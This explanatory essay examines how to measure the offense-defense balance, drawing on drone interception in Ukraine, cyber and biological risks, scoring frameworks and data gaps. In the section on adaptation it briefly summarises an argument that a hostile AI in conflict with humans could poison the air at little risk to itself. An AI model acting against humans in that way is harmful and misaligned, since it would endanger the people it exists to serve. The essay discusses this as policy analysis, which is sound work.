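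The ratio also leaves out the cost of detecting drones. Ukrainian crews use a network of radars, microphones and cameras to decide where to send their interceptors. If the network cost $500 million a year and helped stop 20,000 drones, it would add $25,000 to the cost of each interception. The total would be nearly $29,000, for a ratio of about 0.8 instead of 0.11. If only 200 drones came and all were stopped, the network would add $2.5 million to the cost of each interception.

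A large country has more sites to defend. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* summarizes a study that found Russia has too many scattered sites to protect them all from Ukraine's long-range drones.

### Can defenders saturate the airspace?

Garfinkel and Dafoe were more hopeful with drones than with missiles that growth on both sides would eventually help the defender. They considered swarms, large groups of drones that coordinate with each other. In one scenario they cite, an attacker sends millions of cheap drones at an aircraft carrier and its escorts. They thought it "plausible but far from certain" that a big enough defensive swarm would eventually block such attacks.

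The spring fighting in Ukraine seems to offer some support for this, since both sides launched more drones and fewer of the attacking ones got through. But Ukraine's interceptors also improved, so greater numbers may not explain the result. These interceptors lack most of the features that made Garfinkel and Dafoe hopeful, because each one rams a single target and is destroyed, much like a missile.

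Interceptors that can't catch the jets add nothing to coverage against them, however many the defender has. Ukraine made 100,000 interceptor drones in a year, and Russia got around much of that investment by changing the engines on its drones. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) finds that the gap between launches and interceptions began to widen again in June. Ukraine is now developing faster interceptors. A member of its parliament's defense committee told The New Voice of Ukraine's radio station in September that designing them was possible but making them cheaply in large numbers was a major hurdle (*Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle*, 2026).

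### What autonomy adds

Autonomy saves defenders labor and time. Some Ukrainian interceptors use machine vision to steer themselves during the last part of the chase, so operators need less skill. This helps because Ukraine has had to search for enough people to crew its interception teams. Automation is more useful against faster drones. In 30 seconds, a propeller Shahed covers about 1.5 kilometers and a jet at 500 km/h covers more than four. Former brigade commander Oleksandr Saienko says in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* (2026) that a delay of several dozen seconds may make interception impossible, and that command systems will have to classify targets automatically.

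Autonomy can make attackers' drones less dependent on signals that defenders can jam, and it may also let the drones work together. Ukrainian analysts cited by the Atlantic Council say that Russia is deploying drones that communicate with each other to map Ukraine's air defenses and find ways around them.

Autonomy probably helps defenders more than attackers when the target doesn't move. A drone can already fly to a power station using coordinates entered before launch, while an interceptor has to find and hit a moving drone. The defenders' advantage would shrink if attacking drones could dodge interceptors, or coordinate so that many reached the weakest point together.

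### Have drones revolutionized war?

In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) argued that air war remains a contest between hiding and finding, and that drones had not shifted the military balance toward offense. Drones are vulnerable to air defenses, need expensive supporting equipment and trained operators, and achieve less against an enemy that hides its forces. They tested this argument on the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, and found that drones alone did not have revolutionary effects.

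Some of this has held up. Ukraine stops most Shaheds, and both sides' drones depend on factories, sensors and trained crews. But the skeptics were often writing about a different kind of drone. *Air Defense and the Limits of Drone Technology* (Calcara et al., 2022) focused on reusable medium-altitude aircraft. Vulnerability is a much more serious weakness in a reusable aircraft that costs millions of dollars than in a $35,000 drone that its owner expects to lose.

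*Precise Mass in Action*, a later study of Ukraine's attacks on Russia, rates cheap drones as more effective, finding that the current generation can have a strategic impact on the defender. But Pettyjohn (2024), in *Drones are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine But in an Evolutionary Fashion*, concluded that drones had not fundamentally changed the character of war and would not decide who won in Ukraine.

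These findings are compatible because the attackers have different objectives. The researcher Bob Tollast says in RUSI's *The elite Russian unit hunting Ukraine's drone warriors* (2025) that drones can give defenders at the front a "decisive advantage" by making the battlefield transparent. An army trying to take territory finds it hard to gather troops without being seen. Drones that attack a city's power supply don't need to take territory, and they can do great harm even if only a small fraction get through. Ukraine's civilian death toll in October 2026 was 95% higher than a year earlier, though ballistic missiles also contributed.

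### Attacks by non-state groups

Armed groups can also buy or build drones, and most civilian sites have little protection against them. ACLED (2026), which collects data on armed conflict, reports that Iran and the groups it backs have made civilian infrastructure in the Gulf a core target since February 2026. They have hit energy facilities most often, followed by airports and ports, and have also struck data centers and apartment buildings. This description doesn't separate Iran's attacks from those of the groups it backs, so it is weak evidence of what a group could do without a state's help.

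Yemen's Houthi movement, which Iran has armed, attacked Abu Dhabi with drones and missiles in January 2022 and killed three people. An attacker may not need explosives to cause disruption. In December 2018, reports of drones near the runway closed London's Gatwick Airport for more than a day and affected about 140,000 passengers, and police never identified a culprit.

These cases show that such attacks are possible, but not how common they are. Ukraine's air force tries to track every drone that crosses the border, but a refinery without sensors may not notice a drone that misses, and a group whose drone crashes on the way has no reason to announce it. The number of attempts could therefore be much higher than the number reported.

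The number of attempts largely determines whether protection is worth buying. If a country has 1,000 vulnerable sites and guarding each costs $2 million a year, guarding them all costs $2 billion a year. With ten attacks a year, that is $200 million per attack, while each drone may cost only a few thousand dollars. Guards would make sense at a chemical plant where one hit could kill hundreds of people, but an electricity company might do better to buy spare transformers. With 100 attacks a year, the cost falls to $20 million per attack, and many more sites would be worth guarding.

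## Can the balance be compared from one domain to another?

A government dividing its budget among guarding refineries, preparing for pandemics and repairing software would benefit from a single scale showing where attackers have the largest advantage. *AI Offense-Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* attempts a rough one. It rates biology as "strongly offense dominant" and cybersecurity as "moderately offense dominant," and treats large-scale persuasion and physical defense as less certain. But these ratings, which the post describes as speculative, have no unit, so a reader can't tell how far apart "strongly" and "moderately" are.

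Similar cost ratios can also be misleading when they cover different things. Slayton estimates that sabotaging Iran's centrifuges cost the attackers about ten times what Iran spent on defense. A Shahed drone costs about nine times what Ukraine spends on interceptor drones to stop it. The first ratio compares a whole operation with the security of a whole program, while the second compares one weapon with the few interceptors used against it and leaves out the radars that detect it.

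### Level and direction

Lohn thinks it is "probably not feasible or even desirable" to define a single balance even within cybersecurity. Attackers include states, criminals, terrorists, activists, thrill seekers and insiders. An angry employee with a password may easily do damage that would take outsiders months of skilled work, so a company with the same defenses has a different balance against each. Attackers can also benefit without attacking. Lohn notes that a small country could gain influence over a richer one by threatening it with cheap cyber weapons, even while attacks became rarer.

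He considers a single balance undesirable because the goal is to push the balance toward defense, whichever side is ahead. He thinks the useful question is how AI will shift it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also sets the goal of steering the balance toward safety in each field, often with AI systems that specialize in defense.

*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) expresses this idea as a ratio, R, the effect of a little more offensive AI divided by the effect of a little more defensive AI. Suppose an extra $1 million of attack raises the chance of a breach by one percentage point, and an extra $1 million of defense lowers it by two. R is then 0.5, which favors defense. But if attackers add $3 million for every $1 million that defenders add, the chance of a breach still rises by one point. An R that favors defense today also may not last. In the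 paper's model, R rises as defenders invest more, because each additional dollar of defense achieves less and attackers' AI has more defenses to wear down.

It can be hard to tell from AI's performance even whether the balance is shifting toward offense or defense. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that one model may be better at finding flaws and another at writing repairs, and that the outcome depends on how these abilities interact. Suppose attackers find 100 flaws a year and each stays open for 40 days, for a total of 4,000 days of exposure. AI then helps attackers find 20% more flaws and halves the time it takes to write a repair. If writing a repair originally took 30 of the 40 days and installing it took ten, exposure falls to 3,000 days, which favors defense. If writing took ten days and installing took 30, exposure rises to 4,200 days, which favors offense.

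Lohn seems right to focus on which way the balance is shifting rather than on its level for most decisions about technology, but the level still matters when a single successful attack would be catastrophic. Halving the annual chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1% is a large shift toward defense, yet it leaves a 26% chance of at least one catastrophe over 30 years.

### Averaging different conflicts

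*You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* uses three imaginary countries to show why it is difficult to average measurements from separate conflicts. Countryland builds a wall that protects it from an invasion by Nationplace. A third country, Stateground, has a contagious biological weapon that it has never used against Countryland for fear that the disease would spread back. The wall makes that spread less likely, so a purely defensive structure makes a biological attack more tempting.

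The essay gives each pair of countries one ratio that combines attacks in both directions, with higher figures favoring defense. After Countryland builds the wall, its ratio is 3 with Nationplace and 0.02 with Stateground. The geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 0.24, which favors offense. The ordinary average is 1.5, which favors defense. If both ratios are inverted, so that higher figures favor offense, the ordinary average is 25, which heavily favors offense.

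The geometric mean is the better choice because it leads to the same conclusion whether offense or defense is the numerator of the ratio. But it gives a border war and a pandemic equal weight. The essay suggests weighting conflicts by the harm they could do, which requires estimating that harm first, and leaves the choice of method open.

### Scoring the factors

Another approach is to score the conditions that help attackers or defenders instead of measuring the outcome. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, propose six elements with two dimensions each. They treat society as a whole as the defender and ask how releasing an AI system would affect it, using disinformation as their worked example.

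| Element | Dimensions | Example from disinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Raw capability potential | Breadth; depth | A model with medical expertise can write convincing false health advice, or find subtle errors in it. |
| Accessibility and control | Access level; interaction complexity | A free, unrestricted model lets anyone produce false stories. |
| Adaptability | Modifiability; knowledge transferability | Retraining a model can remove its safeguards, or help it detect new tactics. |
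| Proliferation, diffusion and release methods | Distribution control; reach and integration | A developer can notice misuse if people reach the model only through a monitored service. |
| Safeguards and mitigations | Technical safeguards; monitoring and auditing | Training can make a model less likely to produce false claims. |
| Sociotechnical context | Geopolitical stability; regulatory strength | Foreign governments are more likely to interfere in elections when tensions are high. |

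Suppose two analysts score each dimension from 1 to 5, where 5 means most helpful to attackers. They may disagree about medical expertise, because the framework describes how it helps both sides but not which side it helps more. They would also count some facts several times. For example, publishing a model's weights raises the score on four of the twelve dimensions, because it makes the model more accessible, easier to modify, harder to control and easier to deploy.

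The analysts would also have to decide how to combine the scores. Corsi and colleagues observe that tight control over access can limit the harm from even a very capable system, which suggests multiplying. Suppose one model scores 5 for capability and 1 for access, and another scores 3 and 2. Adding the scores ranks the first model as more dangerous, 6 to 5, but multiplying them ranks the second as more dangerous, also 6 to 5.

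The framework therefore can't yet produce consistent scores, though it is a sensible checklist for comparing two ways of releasing the same model. Corsi and colleagues don't use it to rank domains, and they say a system can favor offense in one domain and defense in another. They leave measurable indicators to future work, and their organization, CARMA, has advertised for someone to develop them. The job ad, *AI Offense-Defense Dynamics Lead Researcher*, describes the framework as "nascent."

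### Problems with the data

Better scoring rules would still need comparable data, and the domains don't share a unit of harm. Americans reported $20.9 billion in losses from internet crime in 2025. Whether that is worse than a disease that kills 5,000 people depends on the dollar value assigned to a life, which is a moral judgment that has nothing to do with how easy either attack is. At $10 million per life, the deaths are equivalent to $50 billion and the disease is worse, but at $2 million per life they are equivalent to $10 billion and the crime is worse.

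Unreported attacks distort success rates, and the distortion differs between domains. Suppose criminals try to break into 1,000 companies and succeed at 50. If half of the successes become public but only 2% of the failures do, an outsider sees 25 successes and 19 failures. The apparent success rate is 57%, but the true rate is 5%. The distortion is much smaller for an air force that tracks every incoming drone.

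Bengio and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that, for most risks, there is limited systematic data on how common and severe AI harms are. Several AI developers that signed a European code of practice have committed to reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. This should improve the count of successful attacks, but it won't show how many attempts failed. Surveys that ask people whether they have been victims avoid some underreporting. According to *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, several such surveys found that about half of all property crime now happens online.

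Rare events provide too few cases to estimate a rate precisely. Ukraine can use thousands of cases a month to calculate how often it stops drones, whereas there has been one fatal biological attack in about 40 years. If attacks occur independently at a constant rate, a 95% confidence interval based on that single attack runs from about one every 1,600 years to one every seven years. Anyone ranking biology against other domains has to account for that range.

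Finally, many people who pay for defense are never attacked. Imagine that ten million people each spend $30 a year on antivirus software, and criminals spend $1 million successfully attacking 10,000 of them. If we count only the victims' spending, defense cost $300,000 and the cost ratio is 3.3, which favors defense. If we count everyone's spending, defense cost $300 million and the ratio is 0.0033, which favors offense. The second figure seems fairer, since the criminals could have chosen anyone, but much of the $300 million also deterred or blocked other attacks.

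*Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) separates the direct and indirect costs of cybercrime from the cost of defending against it. According to the University of Cambridge, they concluded that protection can cost far more than the threat itself. They also found that a small number of gangs are behind many incidents, and recommended spending less on antivirus software and more on policing. If they are right, some of the measured cost of defense reflects poor choices, which Glaser and Kaufmann assume do not occur when they define the balance.

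### Does adaptation keep the balance stable?

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok doubts that new technology changes the offense-defense balance much. In 2023 he pointed out that computing had become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks had neither died out nor overwhelmed the internet. Sequencing a human genome had become about a million times cheaper without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. The share of people who died in war each year showed almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013. He suggested the balance changes little because attackers usually have something to defend as well. An invader has to hold what it conquers, and hackers need to protect their own computers.

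Tabarrok develops the argument in *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance*. He compares forecasts of disaster to the fear that the world would run out of oil, which overlooked how high prices would encourage people to find substitutes. Accurate long-range rifles made it much easier to try to assassinate a president, but the Secret Service responded with armored cars and bulletproof glass. If $10,000 worth of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy would buy any defense that worked and cost less than losing its carriers. The value of what is at risk therefore limits how much the new weapon can cost the defender.

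Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied that deaths in war don't measure the offense-defense balance. The balance concerns a particular pair of opponents, and strong defenses can make a war longer and deadlier, as in the First World War. A temporary advantage can also be decisive, because a conquered state gains nothing when the balance later recovers.

O'Keefe was mainly concerned with a conflict between humans and a hostile AI, which might not need to defend itself against its own weapons. An AI that could do without human labor might poison the air with little risk to itself. Human attackers who don't care whether they survive may not need such a defense either. O'Keefe also argued that the worst wars had become deadlier over time, but he moved away from this claim after a commenter objected that a few extreme wars can't establish a trend.

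Tabarrok's argument works best where an affordable defense exists, there is time to build it, and whoever would suffer the loss also pays for protection. The Secret Service meets these conditions. Many of the companies in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* don't, because customers whose data leak bear much of the harm. But the main problem is that steady harm doesn't imply a steady balance. In an invented example, criminals spend $10 million a year attacking a country's banks, and their takings are proportional to what they spend. New technology then makes each dollar spent on attacks four times as productive.

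| | Defenders spend | Losses | Defenders' total cost | Attackers' cost to steal $100 million | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new technology | $50 million | $100 million | $150 million | $10 million | 0.2 |
| After, if defenders don't respond | $50 million | $400 million | $450 million | $2.5 million | 0.05 |
| After, if defenders respond | $200 million | $100 million | $300 million | $10 million | 0.05 |

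Losses are the same in the first and last rows, but the defenders' total cost has doubled and the cost ratio has moved fourfold toward offense. Comparing losses alone would miss both changes. Adapting was still worthwhile, because it returned losses to their old level and saved the banks $150 million compared with doing nothing.

Tabarrok accepts much of this, since he expects a shift toward offense to lead to more spending on defense instead of more deaths. He cites the US military's cybersecurity budget, which grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, to nearly five times its original size. He attributes this to the economy growing and a larger share of it moving online. He may be right, but a count of attacks alone could not confirm it.

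*Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, which updated the 2012 study seven years later, shows that harm can be stable while defense is expensive. The overall picture of cybercrime had changed little, even though phones had replaced personal computers for most consumers and many services had moved to the cloud. Newer computer crimes cost the typical citizen tens of cents a year, while payment fraud and similar crimes cost tens of dollars. Defending against the infrastructure behind both kinds of crime cost tens of dollars more. Payment fraud had more than doubled in value but had fallen slightly as a share of all payments, so whether it rose or fell depends on whether one measures the money lost or the chance of losing it.

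### Surveys of confidence

Some organizations avoid these difficulties by asking people how prepared they feel. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) reports that 31% of respondents had low confidence in their country's ability to respond to a major cyber incident, up from 26% a year earlier. In the Middle East and North Africa, 84% were highly confident that their country could protect critical infrastructure from attack, compared with 13% in Latin America and the Caribbean. According to AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences*, the survey covered 804 executives, academics, and civil society and public-sector leaders in 92 countries.

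These answers are weak evidence about the offense-defense balance. Confidence could fall because attacks got worse, because respondents learned more about old weaknesses, or because different people took part, and nobody has shown that the confident regions stop more attacks. The answers also vary with a respondent's job. Chief executives were most worried about fraud, while their heads of information security were more concerned about ransomware and suppliers.

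Questions about experience aren't necessarily better. In the same survey, 73% said that cyber-enabled fraud had affected them or someone in their network during 2025. If each respondent was thinking of 100 people, and each person's risk was independent, a rate of only 1.3% per person would produce that result. Questions about what organizations have done are more useful. The share of organizations with a process for checking the security of AI tools rose from 37% to 64%, which is some evidence that defenders are adapting, although the figures are self-reported.

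### What a measurement has to specify

The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* finds no widely accepted framework for evaluating how well AI performs offensive or defensive cyber tasks, or for tracking this over time. It nevertheless concludes that recent advances probably favor attackers in the near term, because AI can speed up their work more easily than it can speed up coordination among defenders. By contrast, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) thinks the advantage can be measured and shaped, though it expects the advantage to differ between tools.

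Measuring one tool or one kind of attack at a time does seem feasible if researchers state six things:

- **Objective:** what the attacker is trying to achieve.
- **Actors:** who is attacking, who is defending, and what each can already do.
- **Success threshold:** what counts as a successful attack or defense.
- **Spending:** what both sides pay, including for failed attempts and shared defenses.
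- **Time period:** when the measurement took place and how long each side had.
- **Remaining harm:** what damage still occurs after the defenders have done their work.

Leaving out any of these can change the answer. In the matches run by Balassone and colleagues, for example, AI defenders succeeded 54% or 15% of the time, depending on the threshold for success. The matches were also too short to include the weeks a hospital might take to install a repair, so neither figure applies to hospitals.

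The table shows how much of this information is available in each domain.

| | Cyber intrusion | Biological attack | Forgery | Drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Objective** | Yes: for example, copy a particular file | Yes: for example, start an outbreak that spreads | Yes: for example, get a bank to pay on a false request | Yes: hit a particular site |
| **Actors** | Partly: known in tests, often unknown in real attacks | Partly: novices in trials, but few real attackers to study | Partly: detectors and targets known, forgers often unknown | Yes in Ukraine; often unknown for non-state groups |
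| **Success threshold** | Yes: researchers can check whether the file was copied | Partly: easy to state, but nobody can safely test a whole attack | Yes: the payment goes through | Yes: the drone gets past the defenses and hits the site |
| **Attacker's spending** | Partly: software can record it in tests, but criminals' costs are hidden | No: the cost of a successful attack is unknown | Partly: tools have prices, but labor and failures go unrecorded | Partly: estimates of each drone's price vary |
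| **Defender's spending** | Partly: budgets exist, but many defenses are shared | Partly: most spending also covers natural disease | Partly: detectors have prices, but staff time is rarely counted | Partly: interceptors have prices, but sensor networks are harder to cost |
| **Time period** | Yes, but results soon go out of date | Partly: trials have dates, but attacks are too rare to show a trend | Yes, but new generators soon make results out of date | Yes: monthly or even weekly figures |
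| **Remaining harm** | Partly: many losses go unreported | No: only models and natural outbreaks offer a guide | Partly: fraud losses exist, but AI's share is uncertain | Partly: damage and deaths are visible, but missiles cause some of them |

The drone column is the most complete because Ukraine can observe most of the weapons and defenders have good reason to count them. The biological column is the least complete, although a single successful biological attack could do the most harm. A ranking of the domains based on today's figures would therefore partly reflect how easy attacks are to observe.

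Comparing a domain with itself over time is more reliable. If researchers repeat the same test every six months with the same objective, threshold and budget, they can learn whether newer AI has helped attackers or defenders more. A government deciding which domain to fund needs to know how much harm an extra million dollars would prevent in each. It can estimate this without ranking the domains by how much they favor offense, but it still has to decide how to compare deaths with financial losses.

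Some of the gaps would take little effort to fill. Researchers who run AI agents against each other could publish what each side's attempts cost, and banks could record the forged payment requests they reject as well as the ones they pay.
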